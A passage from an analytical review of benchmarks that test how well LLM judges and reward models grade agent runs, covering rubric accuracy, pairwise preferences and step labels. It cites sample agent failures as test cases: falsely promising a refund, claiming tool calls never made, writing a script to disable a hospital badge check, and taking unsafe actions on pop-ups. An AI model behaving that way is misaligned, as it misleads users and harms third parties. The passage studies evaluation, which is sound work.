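The best judges roughly match the human averages, but the two human groups scored very differently on coding. GPT-5.4 beat the internal group by about three points and trailed the hired team by more than five. The comparison also slightly favours the humans, because any answer both groups agreed on automatically became the gold label.

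Coding criteria fall into four categories: the requested outcome, planning, tool use, and the rules set by the system or project. The median judge scored about 76 on tool use and on rules, and about 81 on the requested outcome and on planning. Peng and colleagues explain that to check tool use and rules, a judge has to follow tool formats, tool outputs and project constraints through the entire trajectory, and can't rely on whether the final task looks complete. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring lowest on the requested outcome.

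The category scores are also rough. Only about 92 criteria concern tool use. If agents failed them as often as other coding criteria, about 16 were unmet, and one extra mistake on those 16 would lower a judge's score by about three points.

### How judges misread criteria

Peng and colleagues read the errors of the strongest judges and found two main kinds. The judges sometimes accept partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and sometimes add a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain.

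The first kind occurred when a criterion required the agent to replace several similar tests with one parameterised test. GPT-5.4 saw some parameterised tests in the trajectory and marked the criterion as met, although other tests were still repetitive. An example of the second kind comes from a research report that described how a GitHub filter blocks matches with public code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report because it hadn't explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard.

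Some gold labels are debatable too. One criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created, and Gemini accepted this because the agent already had the contents. The gold label counts it as a violation. Many programmers would agree with Gemini, but the annotators had instructions to apply explicit requirements strictly.

A judge can also assess something other than the criterion. In a simplified case based on a real one, a user asked an assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refused, citing a hidden rule it had been told not to mention. The criterion was about keeping the instructions hidden, but the judge passed the assistant because it had protected the key.

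The best judges make different mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. This suggests a panel of different models could catch some of each other's errors, although the researchers only tested repeated votes from the same model.

A judge's strictness also varies with the material. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two judges sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and often accepted near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. A developer who picks a judge for its strictness should check it on the kind of output it will judge.

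### Batching, prompts and repeated votes

Checking ten criteria separately means sending a 49,000-token trajectory to the judge ten times, so putting several criteria in one call is much cheaper. Peng and colleagues tested grouping criteria on a fifth of their benchmark with six models. It made little consistent difference for research reports, but for coding, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 lost 35.4, which would lower GLM-5.1's score on the full coding set from 80.8 to 45.4, worse than guessing.

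The researchers attribute the losses to having to make several decisions about the same long trajectory. Formatting errors may also have contributed, because the benchmark replaces any answer its software can't read with a random one. Either way, a developer who wants to batch criteria to save money should first measure how much accuracy this loses.

Changes to the prompt had less predictable effects. On coding trajectories, a version that told the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The evidence for this is mixed, because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models and its score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's.

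Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority answer. If one answer is right with probability p, and repeated answers are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p, the chance that a single vote is right, is 0.8, taking the majority of three independent votes raises the chance of a right answer to about 0.90, because voting reduces random mistakes. When p is 0.3, voting lowers the chance to about 0.22, because it reinforces mistakes the judge makes consistently.

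GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in more than half of nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria. A single vote was right on 10.5% of those criteria, while a majority vote of nine was right on none. The model's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but fell by 3.6 with nine. Most of the other models gained from voting, by up to 4.5 points on coding, mainly from the first three to five votes.

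### How errors on single criteria add up

A judge that scores 90% on single criteria can still be unreliable on a whole rubric. If it has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten criteria, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Accuracy has to be very high before long rubrics come out entirely right:

| Accuracy on each criterion | 4 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
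|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

The damage from wrong verdicts depends on how a developer uses them. If the score is the share of criteria met, one wrong verdict out of ten changes it by 0.1, and errors in opposite directions cancel. This score may be accurate enough to rank attempts.

If a run must meet every criterion to pass, the judge wrongly fails good runs more often than it wrongly passes bad ones. A judge that is 90% accurate on each criterion passes a flawless run on the ten-criterion rubric only 35% of the time. It passes a run that broke exactly one criterion about 4% of the time, since it has to miss that failure and get the other nine criteria right.

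*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents acting as personal assistants on a simulated computer. Its 184 tasks have 6.5 criteria each on average, and a judge checks each criterion in a separate call. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average rubric score of 81.8 but met every criterion on only 55.4% of tasks. If the judge made independent errors on 10% of criteria, even a flawless agent would be marked as meeting every criterion on only about 50% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than that, so the judge is probably more than 90% accurate on criteria that agents meet, or else its errors cluster in particular tasks.

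Errors probably cluster. In the hotel task, a judge that accepted the agent's promise of a refund could wrongly pass both the cancellation and honesty criteria. With clustering, more rubrics are scored without errors, but those with errors tend to have several.

A rubric shows what went wrong in a run only if its individual verdicts are right. In Run A, a grader can wrongly fail the new booking and wrongly pass the cancellation, and the score will still be 0.50.

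### Who writes the criteria

The judges in RuVerBench receive a criterion that people have written and checked for clarity, so they only have to find the evidence. A developer with a new task must first decide what to look for, which is often harder.

The hotel rubric shows why that choice matters. Suppose its writer had included only the first two criteria, that the agent finds the right booking and reserves a new hotel for the requested dates. Run A meets both, so an error-free judge would give it full marks and get a perfect score on RuVerBench's measure. To prevent this, the writer has to foresee that an agent might cancel a booking without checking the refund rule.

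Many benchmark builders have a model draft the criteria and then ask people to review them. Jang and colleagues used a coding agent to write the rubrics for their personal-assistant tasks. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task and confirmed that every criterion could be checked from a screenshot. This requirement makes the criteria easier to judge, but it may exclude faults that don't appear on a screen.

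*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent's behaviour favours. A model writes a separate rubric for each of 4,335 tasks. Each rubric item has criteria for a score of 0, 1 or 2, based on how strongly the behaviour supports one of the values. Psychologists proofread all the rubrics and repaired or rewrote 373 of them, about 9%.

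Dong and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of psychologists on 100 trajectories. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.91 out of 1. The judge and the psychologists also agreed in 92.0% of cases on which value the agent leaned towards, or that it was a near tie. Since both used the same finished rubrics, this is good evidence that the judge applies a rubric much as a psychologist would. If a rubric omitted an important behaviour, neither would score it, and they would still agree.

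A developer could also try to learn the criteria from known results. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called RubricForge. A judge starts with a generic rubric and applies it to a few trajectories whose outcomes are known. A model then reads the trajectories the judge got wrong and proposes a revision. The method keeps the revision if it agrees with the outcomes in a separate validation set at least as often as the best rubric so far. After many rounds, it freezes the best rubric and applies it to new trajectories.

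The researchers tested the method on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the final state of a database determines success. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and judge. On 62 test trajectories, 10 of them successful, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes found (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fail" | 83.9% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
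| Generic rubric | 72.6% | 2 | 9 | 51% |
| RubricForge rubric | 77.4% | 2 | 6 | 54% |

The balanced accuracies, calculated here from the counts, are barely better than guessing. The whole advantage over the generic rubric comes from three trajectories, and Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant. They argue that wrongly passed failures matter more than overall accuracy, because passing a failure can put a broken agent into use, while failing a success only leads to a retry. That is often true, but a judge that fails every trajectory also has no wrongly passed failures, so a low count means little unless the judge also recognizes successes, and this one missed eight out of ten. The researchers also say that the number of wrongly passed failures roughly halved, but it fell by a third. On a second benchmark, which covers online shopping,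 it fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

Criteria learned this way may also penalize behavior that is common in failed runs, even when a run succeeds. One of the five criteria treats repeated lookups as a sign that the agent failed to verify an order. In the hotel task, Run B searched twice because its first dates were wrong, but it still did everything the user wanted.

RubricForge's explanations can also point to the wrong fault. In one of the three trajectories that accounted for the difference, a booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, and the agent told the user that the booking had succeeded. The new rubric correctly failed the run, but Quinn and colleagues list verifying the user's identity as the main criterion for this verdict.

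## Benchmarks that use pairwise preferences

In a pairwise benchmark, a reward model only has to pick the better of two runs or two actions, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. Benchmark builders put most of their effort into the worse option. If it is obviously bad, every reward model picks the other one, and the benchmark can't separate strong models from weak ones.

### Building pairs of whole runs

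Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, from complete runs of up to 64 turns. It has 1,171 pairs, and both agents in a pair had the same task and the same tools. The pairs fall into four families:

| Family | Pairs | Most common faults in the worse run |
|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Repeats calls needlessly or finishes only part of the task |
| Error recovery | 361 | Repeats a failed call without changing it |
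| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Claims to have used a tool that it never called |
| Safety refusal | 51 | Helps with a harmful request |

About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts. The researchers had several models try each task under different prompts and settings, producing both good runs and realistic failures. Another 8% come from fixed rules, such as dropping the user's budget limit or repeating a call that has just failed. For the remaining 22%, a model edited a high-scoring run to introduce a single fault.

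These edits change only the agent's text, not the recorded tool calls and outputs. In the hotel task, an editor could replace Run B's honest closing message with a false promise of a refund, but couldn't replace its refund lookup with a blind cancellation. So the edited runs test whether a judge checks what the agent claims, and examples of bad actions have to come from the natural runs and the rules.

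The preferences come from rubric scores, and each run's score is the median of three judges' ratings from 1 to 5. The published list includes only two models for this work, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so the three ratings may not come from three different models. A further review settles cases where the ratings are two or more points apart, the judges disagree about a serious fault, or two candidates tie. After the scores produce a pair, a judge compares the two runs directly, and the researchers keep the pair only if the result matches the scores.

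Scoring each attempt first takes much less work than comparing attempts directly. For ten attempts at one task, three judges give 30 ratings. The same attempts form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair would take 135 judgements, each on two trajectories.

Two human annotators also compared the runs in 291 of the pairs, including all 51 safety pairs. Cohen's kappa between them ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety, or agreement on about 86% and 93% of pairs if each answer is equally common. People can evidently apply these rubrics consistently. But the gold labels come from the AI panel, and these figures don't measure how often people would have chosen the same run as the panel.

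### Results on whole runs

A judge that reads two runs in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. Wang and colleagues therefore show it each pair in both orders and average the results. They also tested scalar reward models, which read one run at a time and give it a number; the run with the higher number wins. The table shows five of the 21 models, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Type | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Irrelevant tools | Safety |
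|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Judge | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | 69.1 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Judge | 66.8 | 64.7 | 74.9 | 57.8 | 40.7 |

The average gives equal weight to seven subsets, four of which are planning tasks of different length and difficulty. Eight of the twelve general judges and the best scalar model score between 68.5% and 70.0%. The standard error of such an average is about 1.6 points, so their ranking within this group is unreliable. Developers have since released stronger models.

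The differences between subsets are much larger. Safety scores for the general judges range from 40.7% to 84.8%, while the scalar models all score between 49% and 59%, close to guessing. On error recovery, the best scalar model scores 75.4%, slightly above the best judge's 74.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models can use explicit signals such as error messages but are weaker at following the logic of a plan.

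GPT-5 scored 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning, but on only 73 pairs, so the result is consistent with guessing. Still, Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 60.2% on the same pairs, and it would be surprising if it understands long plans better than GPT-5.

The rubric may explain part of the gap. One or two redundant calls lower a complete and correct run from 5 to 4, and a one-point difference is enough to form a pair. In one published example, a user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, and then for several calculations based on it. The rejected agent answers everything correctly but calculates the sum twice. A judge that mainly checks whether the user got the right answers has almost no basis for choosing between the runs in such a pair. A strong model could reasonably give a repeated call less weight than the rubric's writers did.

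### What happens as runs get longer

Accuracy stays fairly steady for inputs below about 4,000 tokens. Beyond 32,000 tokens, it drops sharply for judges that compare two trajectories, and several fall below 50%. The accuracy of scalar models declines more smoothly. Wang and colleagues think the judges lose accuracy because they have to process both trajectories in one prompt.

But very few pairs can be that long, so the collapse is probably based on only a handful. The longest single run in the benchmark is 29,622 tokens, including the description of the tools, and the averages for the seven subsets range from about 1,200 to 6,600. Even the two longest planning runs would total only about 35,000 tokens.

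Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture:

| Turns | General judges | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

By this measure, the judges do better on the longest runs than on the shortest, while the scalar models fall to near guessing. Both results can be true, because a run with many turns may still contain little text if each message is brief. Judges may handle many small steps well but large volumes of text badly. The mix of tasks also matters, because pairs about irrelevant tools have a median of two turns and so make up much of the first row.

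### How judges pick the wrong run

Wang and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes and found several recurring ones. When the user changes the request partway through, weak judges often prefer the run that completed the original plan. In the hotel task, such a judge would reward an agent for booking the original dates after the user had asked for different ones. When none of the tools is relevant, judges often prefer an agent that calls some anyway over one that answers the question directly. They also tend to treat any retry after an error as a recovery, even if the agent repeats the failed call unchanged.

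In safety tasks, judges often miss a violation that comes after many harmless turns. In one pair, a long conversation about a hospital's computer systems ends with the user asking for a script to switch off a badge check on the hospital's tablets. The rejected agent writes the script, while the preferred one refuses and suggests asking for an emergency exception. Judges also tend to prefer an agent that says it lacks the tools over one that refuses on principle.

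Length may also explain the safety scores. Wang and colleagues tried to match the two runs in each pair for length, and in the other families the averages are nearly equal. In the safety family, the rejected runs average 2,233 tokens and the preferred ones 1,219. Both figures include the same list of tools, and without it the rejected runs are about 2.7 times as long as the preferred ones. Some difference is expected, since a script takes more words than a refusal. But a judge that always picked the shorter run could score well without assessing safety, and a judge biased toward long answers could score below 50%.

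Some of the tested judges also helped to make the material. No model both produced and labelled runs, but Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 produced runs and were later tested as judges. GPT-5 wrote some of the edited versions. A judge that favours its own writing could gain or lose from this overlap. GPT-5 would more likely lose, because the edits were meant to make runs worse. The benchmark could also be biased towards relatives of the labelling models, but there is no consistent sign of this in the scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash lead on safety and irrelevant tools but score close to chance on hard planning.

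### Two actions from the same point

A benchmark can tie a preference to one step by giving both options the same history and varying only the next action. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 cases of this kind, drawn from four existing sets of tool-use tasks. Each case includes the conversation so far, the tool descriptions, a right action and a wrong one.

In offline sampling, a model is given a known correct run up to some step and proposes the next action. If the proposal differs in substance from the correct action, the two form a pair. The proposal is never carried out, and the next case continues from the correct run. In the hotel task, the model is given the correct run through step 3 and proposes cancelling the old booking. The correct action is to look up the refund rule, so these two actions form a pair.

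Offline sampling can label a good action as wrong when a task has several good solutions. For example, the model might propose booking the new hotel before checking the refund rule. This does no harm, but it differs from the correct run, so it would count as wrong unless a later check removed it.

In online sampling, the agent attempts the whole task and the researchers keep only failed runs. A language model then compares each failed run with a reference solution, finds the first incorrect step and writes a better action for it. These mistakes are more realistic because they can build on one another. But the first incorrect step may not be the one that made the run fail. The instructions for one of the task sets count any wrong tool parameter as an error, so the first error in Run A is the search with the wrong dates at step 2, which did no lasting harm. The pair would test whether a reward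 model detects the wrong dates, and the benchmark would leave out the irreversible cancellation at step 4.

To remove bad labels, Li, Yao and colleagues used three models (GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) to judge whether the supposedly right action was strictly better than the wrong one. They kept a case if all three answers were yes and dropped it if all three were no. People checked some of the cases with split votes. In a random sample of 100 verified cases, human judgements matched the result in 96.

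The researchers also trained a small reward model of their own from Qwen3-4B, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for picking the right action. The last column of this table leaves out one of the four task sets, BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard):

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 84.8 |
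| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 76.0 |

The small model has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. It was trained on more than half of the benchmark's cases, all from BFCL and ToolSandbox. The training and test cases share no instructions, but they use the same tools and the same method of making pairs. On the other three task sets combined, the small model trails the two larger models by more than eight points.

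Training helped on unfamiliar tools. On GTA and ToolTalk, which supplied no training data, the small model's average rose from 64.9% to 79.0%. Two other versions, trained to imitate correct answers, fell to 51.6% and 56.0% on the same sets. Reward models built for mathematics or web navigation scored close to chance, averaging between 49% and 53%.

Li, Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper way to make training pairs, by having a model insert a mistake into a correct run. This raised accuracy on GTA by more than a fifth, but on ToolTalk it made little difference and slightly lowered the score of one version. The inserted mistakes may not resemble the ones agents make.

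### Why strong models fail on BFCL

*ToolPRMBench* tested fourteen models that had not been trained on its cases, and thirteen of them scored below 50% on BFCL, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5's 44.1% could be due to chance, since the test set has only 111 cases, but Qwen3-4B's 30.1% is about four standard errors below 50%. A model that didn't understand the cases would score around 50%, so one that scores well below that must prefer the wrong action for some systematic reason.

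The result is especially odd because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped to filter the labels. If every BFCL case had passed the filter with three votes, GPT-5 would have endorsed the right action each time, yet it chose that action in fewer than half of the cases in the test. Li, Yao and colleagues don't explain the low scores, but cases with split votes could account for some of the difference. The filter's question was also easier to agree with because, as they describe it, the filter presented one action as better and asked for confirmation, while the test asked for a blind choice.

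Wrong labels are probably a small part of the answer. If the sample of 100 verified cases had the same mix as the benchmark, about 36 came from BFCL. Even if all four disagreements with human judgement were among them, only about 11% of the BFCL labels would be wrong.

One published example suggests that a better explanation is a preference for visible progress. A user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The right action is to change the working directory first, because this copy command accepts only names in the current directory, and the wrong action is to copy the files immediately. A judge that skims the tool description will prefer the action that appears to do what the user asked. The same problem arises at step 4 of the hotel task, where looking up the refund rule seems to achieve less than cancelling the booking. If many BFCL cases are like this, the preference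 would push scores below 50%, and training on 243 similar cases would correct it.

The trained model could also have scored well on BFCL by recognising the annotator's style, without understanding the tools. BFCL is one of the task sets on which the researchers used online sampling, where the agent writes the wrong action and the annotating model writes the right one. Style can't fully explain the result, because the ToolSandbox pairs came from the same method and the model scored only 70.0% on them. Testing the model without the history and tool descriptions would show how much of the 86.4% depends on style.

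### Single function calls

Two other benchmarks draw on BFCL. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduced FC-RewardBench, which has 1,500 pairs of function calls. Each pair responds to a single user request, with no earlier tool use. The correct calls are BFCL's official answers, and the wrong ones came from 25 models of very different sizes. In 650 pairs the wrong call contains an incorrect value, such as five players instead of six, and in 403 it names the wrong function. All six judges scored above 80%, and most existing scalar reward models did worse. A scalar model that Agarwal and colleagues trained for function calls scored highest.

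Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, found these wrong calls too easy for powerful reward models. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, takes its wrong answers from seven strong function-calling models and adds multi-turn tasks. It has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks. For the multi-turn tasks, they found it hard to pinpoint the single failing call, so each label compares all the agent's calls from the failed turn with all the reference calls for that turn.

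The scoring rule is also stricter. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, which changes what counts as guessing:

| Reward model | Average of both orders | Both orders must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Judge that always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Scalar model that gives random scores | 50% | 50% |

The best general judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 64.2%, weighted by the number of pairs in each subset. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an older and much smaller scalar model, scored 71.2%. This doesn't show that the scalar model is better, because Claude's score counts only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders. It was probably right in one order on some of the others. Averaging the orders, as Wang and colleagues do, would put its score between 64.2% and 82.1%.

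The best score overall, 71.9%, went to a judge that Li, Tu and colleagues trained from a small Qwen model on 30,000 other pairs. No general judge scored above 41.2% on the multi-turn tasks. Because the order of the answers can lower a judge's score so much under this rule, these scores don't show whether the judges preferred the wrong calls or changed their choices when the order changed.

### Web pages and screenshots

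WebRewardBench, from *Web-Shepherd* (2025), tests reward models for web agents with five candidate actions at each step instead of two. The first measure is how often the reward model ranks the preferred action first, which guessing does 20% of the time. The second counts a whole trajectory as correct only if the preferred action comes first at every step, so errors on single steps add up, as they do over the criteria of a long rubric. The third is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the preferred action comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Guessing gives about 0.46, so a value near 0.5 is barely better than guessing. The reward model from *Web-Shepherd* doesn't seem to transfer well to other tools, since its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 49.2% in *ToolPRMBench*.

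*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that work from images and is unrelated to the similarly named web-agent rubrics of Lù and colleagues. It contains 1,136 pairs of responses at single steps, in settings that include websites, phones, driving and the game Minecraft. Ten models wrote the responses, the researchers paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and three graduate students removed pairs with wrong labels.

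Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average, 61.6%. On safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.4%. The worst results came from websites with malicious pop-ups, where GPT-4o chose the safe response in 17.5% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15.0%. These models date from 2024, so the figures show little about current ones.

The way Men and colleagues selected their pairs also lowers the scores. For each question, they tried ten pairs on three small models and kept one of medium or high difficulty. The same three models later averaged 38.5%, 44.8% and 49.2%. Scores below 50% are unsurprising because these models' mistakes determined which pairs were kept. If larger models make similar mistakes, the selection lowers their scores too. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would prefer the unsafe action 85% of the time in ordinary use.

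### What a pair leaves out

The better option in a pair can still be bad. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a parent asks whether to leave early for soccer practice because of a storm. The agents' only tools search for wallpaper, but both agents offer to look up the weather with other tools. The rejected agent loses because it also asks which weather website the parent prefers, although it can't open any. The researchers say that preferred runs score highly and pass the critical checks, but this one clearly fails the user. The benchmark gives a judge no extra credit for recognising that both runs failed.

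Li, Tu and colleagues built 30,000 training pairs in which, by design, the preferred answer can also be wrong. They score a function call by the share of its arguments that match the reference answer, and the two calls in a pair only need different scores. Suppose the right booking call has a city, an arrival date and a departure date. A call with one wrong date scores 2/3 and a call with two wrong dates scores 1/3, so the first becomes the preferred answer even though both would book the wrong nights.

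This matters whenever a developer has to decide whether a single run or action is acceptable. An agent about to cancel a booking needs a yes or no, which a reward model may not be able to give even if it ranks every pair correctly. Developers who filter training data by keeping every run above a fixed score have the same problem. Suppose a scalar model scores Run B at 0.4 and Run A at 0.3, and scores a good and a bad run of an easier task at 0.9 and 0.8. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that lets in Run B also lets in the bad run of the easier task.

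A judge also gets full credit on a pair if it makes the right choice for the wrong reason. In Plan-RewardBench, the labelling judges record specific faults along with their scores, and the tested judges write a critique before or after choosing, but the accuracy score uses only the choice. With Runs A and B, a judge could choose B because its closing message is more detailed and miss the cancellation. It would get the same mark as a judge that found the mistake at step 4.

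## Benchmarks that label every step

To label steps, an annotator has to read a whole trajectory and judge every action by itself rather than against an alternative. AgentProcessBench contains 8,509 step labels on 1,000 trajectories, all from human annotators.

### Building AgentProcessBench

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks each from HotpotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-Bench. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has harder research questions, for which the agents could search the web and read local files. τ²-Bench is the successor to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. Five agents, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted all 200 tasks, and 472 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded.

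Most of the runs are fairly short. Successful HotpotQA runs average 2.7 steps, and failed τ²-Bench runs average 15.8. The published statistics imply that about 11% of all runs have 16 steps or more.

The labels are +1, 0 and −1, as in the hotel task. Annotators for mathematics benchmarks often look only for errors. But an agent in an unfamiliar system has to try things out, and the neutral label keeps it from being penalized for that. If the agent opens a valid web address and the page no longer exists, the step gets 0. If it then retries the address without changing anything, that step usually gets −1.

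### Errors that carry forward

Run A shows little of the benchmark's error-propagation rule, which extends a −1 to later steps that depend on the mistake, because its agent corrected the wrong dates straight away. Suppose instead that the agent had believed the empty search result:

| Step | Judged separately | With error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Searches with the wrong dates and finds nothing | −1 | −1 |
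| 3. Searches in the next town | +1 | −1 |
| 4. Offers the user a hotel there | +1 | −1 |
| 5. Looks up the refund rule for the old booking | +1 | +1 |
| 6. Tells the user that the first town is full | −1 | −1 |

Steps 3 and 4 would make sense if the first town were full, but that belief is false, so they get no credit under the rule. Step 5 doesn't depend on that belief.

Admitting a mistake can also end the −1 labels. For example, an annotator could give +1 to the honest message after the blind cancellation in Run C, even though the money can't be recovered. So the labels record whether the agent is still relying on its mistake, not whether the task can still succeed.

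Propagation also makes many labels depend on one decision. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a 30-step run and every later step depends on it, 27 steps get −1. A judge that misses the mistake may get all 27 wrong. Fan and colleagues also tried scoring attempts without the propagation rule, and whether this helped depended on the judge.

### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion.

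Pilot studies showed that steps in GAIA and τ²-Bench were often ambiguous, so the researchers gave annotators the official solutions and the labels proposed by three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They told the annotators to verify every step themselves. The final labels match the three models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators clearly didn't just copy them.

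To check for subtler influence, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 of the trajectories without the model answers. This group's labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. The researchers compare this with the original 89.1% and conclude that the model answers mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias.

I think that comparison is slightly generous, because the 89.1% measures agreement between two individuals, whereas the new group's answers were compared with the final labels. If the final label was always one of the two original answers, the original annotators matched it on about 95% of steps on average. The new group would have scored lower anyway because it had no part in settling the labels, but the model answers could account for some of the gap.

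The 84.1% is also useful for interpreting judges' scores, because a reward model that scored far above it would be reproducing these annotators' habits better than other people can.

### Scores on steps and on first errors

The benchmark has two measures:

step accuracy = steps with the right label / all steps

first-error accuracy = trajectories with the right first error / all trajectories

For the second, the judge's first −1 must fall on the same step as the annotators' first −1. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, and the table shows some of their results as percentages. The last row is a calculation explained below.

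| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, with extended reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with extended reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Always answers "correct" | about 63 | at least 20 |

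The two measures correlate at 0.90 across models, but they can rank a pair of models differently. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scores eight points higher than GPT-5.2 on steps but three points lower on first errors.

First-error accuracy looks like the better guide to what went wrong in a run, because a judge can't earn it by labelling the consequences of a mistake. However, it also credits trajectories in which neither the judge nor the annotators marked any error. If 30% of the trajectories had no error and a judge recognised all of those, a score of 65.8% would mean that it found the right step in only about 51% of the others:

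(0.658 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 0.51

The real share of error-free trajectories is at least a fifth. The 102 successful BFCL runs contain about 45 wrong steps, so even if each were in a different run, 57 runs would have no error. The same reasoning gives at least 100 error-free runs in HotpotQA and 42 in GAIA, or about 200 of the 1,000 in total. The true number is probably much higher, since one mistake often leads to several −1 labels in the same run. A judge that never marks an error gets full credit for every error-free run.

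### The score for always answering "correct"

Such a judge also does surprisingly well on steps. Its step accuracy is simply the share of steps that the annotators marked +1, which we can work out from the benchmark's statistics. In BFCL, the 148 failed runs average 9.6 steps, of which 64.3% are correct, and the 102 successful runs average 11.5 steps, of which 91.8% are correct. The share is therefore

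(148 × 9.6 × 0.643 + 102 × 11.5 × 0.918) / (148 × 9.6 + 102 × 11.5) = 1,990 / 2,594 ≈ 76.7%

The same calculation for the other sets gives:

| | Steps | Marked +1 | Always "correct" | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 898 | 476 | 53.0 | 72.1 | 75.8 |
| GAIA | 1,635 | 622 | 38.0 | 66.3 | 79.7 |
| BFCL | 2,594 | 1,990 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 3,547 | 2,344 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 83.4 |
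| All steps | 8,673 | 5,432 | 62.6 | 70.1 | 81.6 |

The published averages imply about 2% more steps than the benchmark has, so these percentages are approximate. The plain average of the four sets is 58.5%, but the benchmark's overall scores pool all the steps, so the comparable figure is 62.6%.

Eight of the 20 models score below 62.6% overall. On BFCL, 17 of them score below 76.7%, including GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 can still be useful there because it can find errors, unlike a judge that always answers "correct". But a step accuracy of 72% isn't evidence of skill unless we also know what share of the steps were correct. Balanced accuracy over the three labels would be more informative, because always answering "correct" would then score 33%.

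Neutral steps make up about 5% of the total, so a judge that never labeled a step neutral would lose only about five points.

### What the judges get wrong

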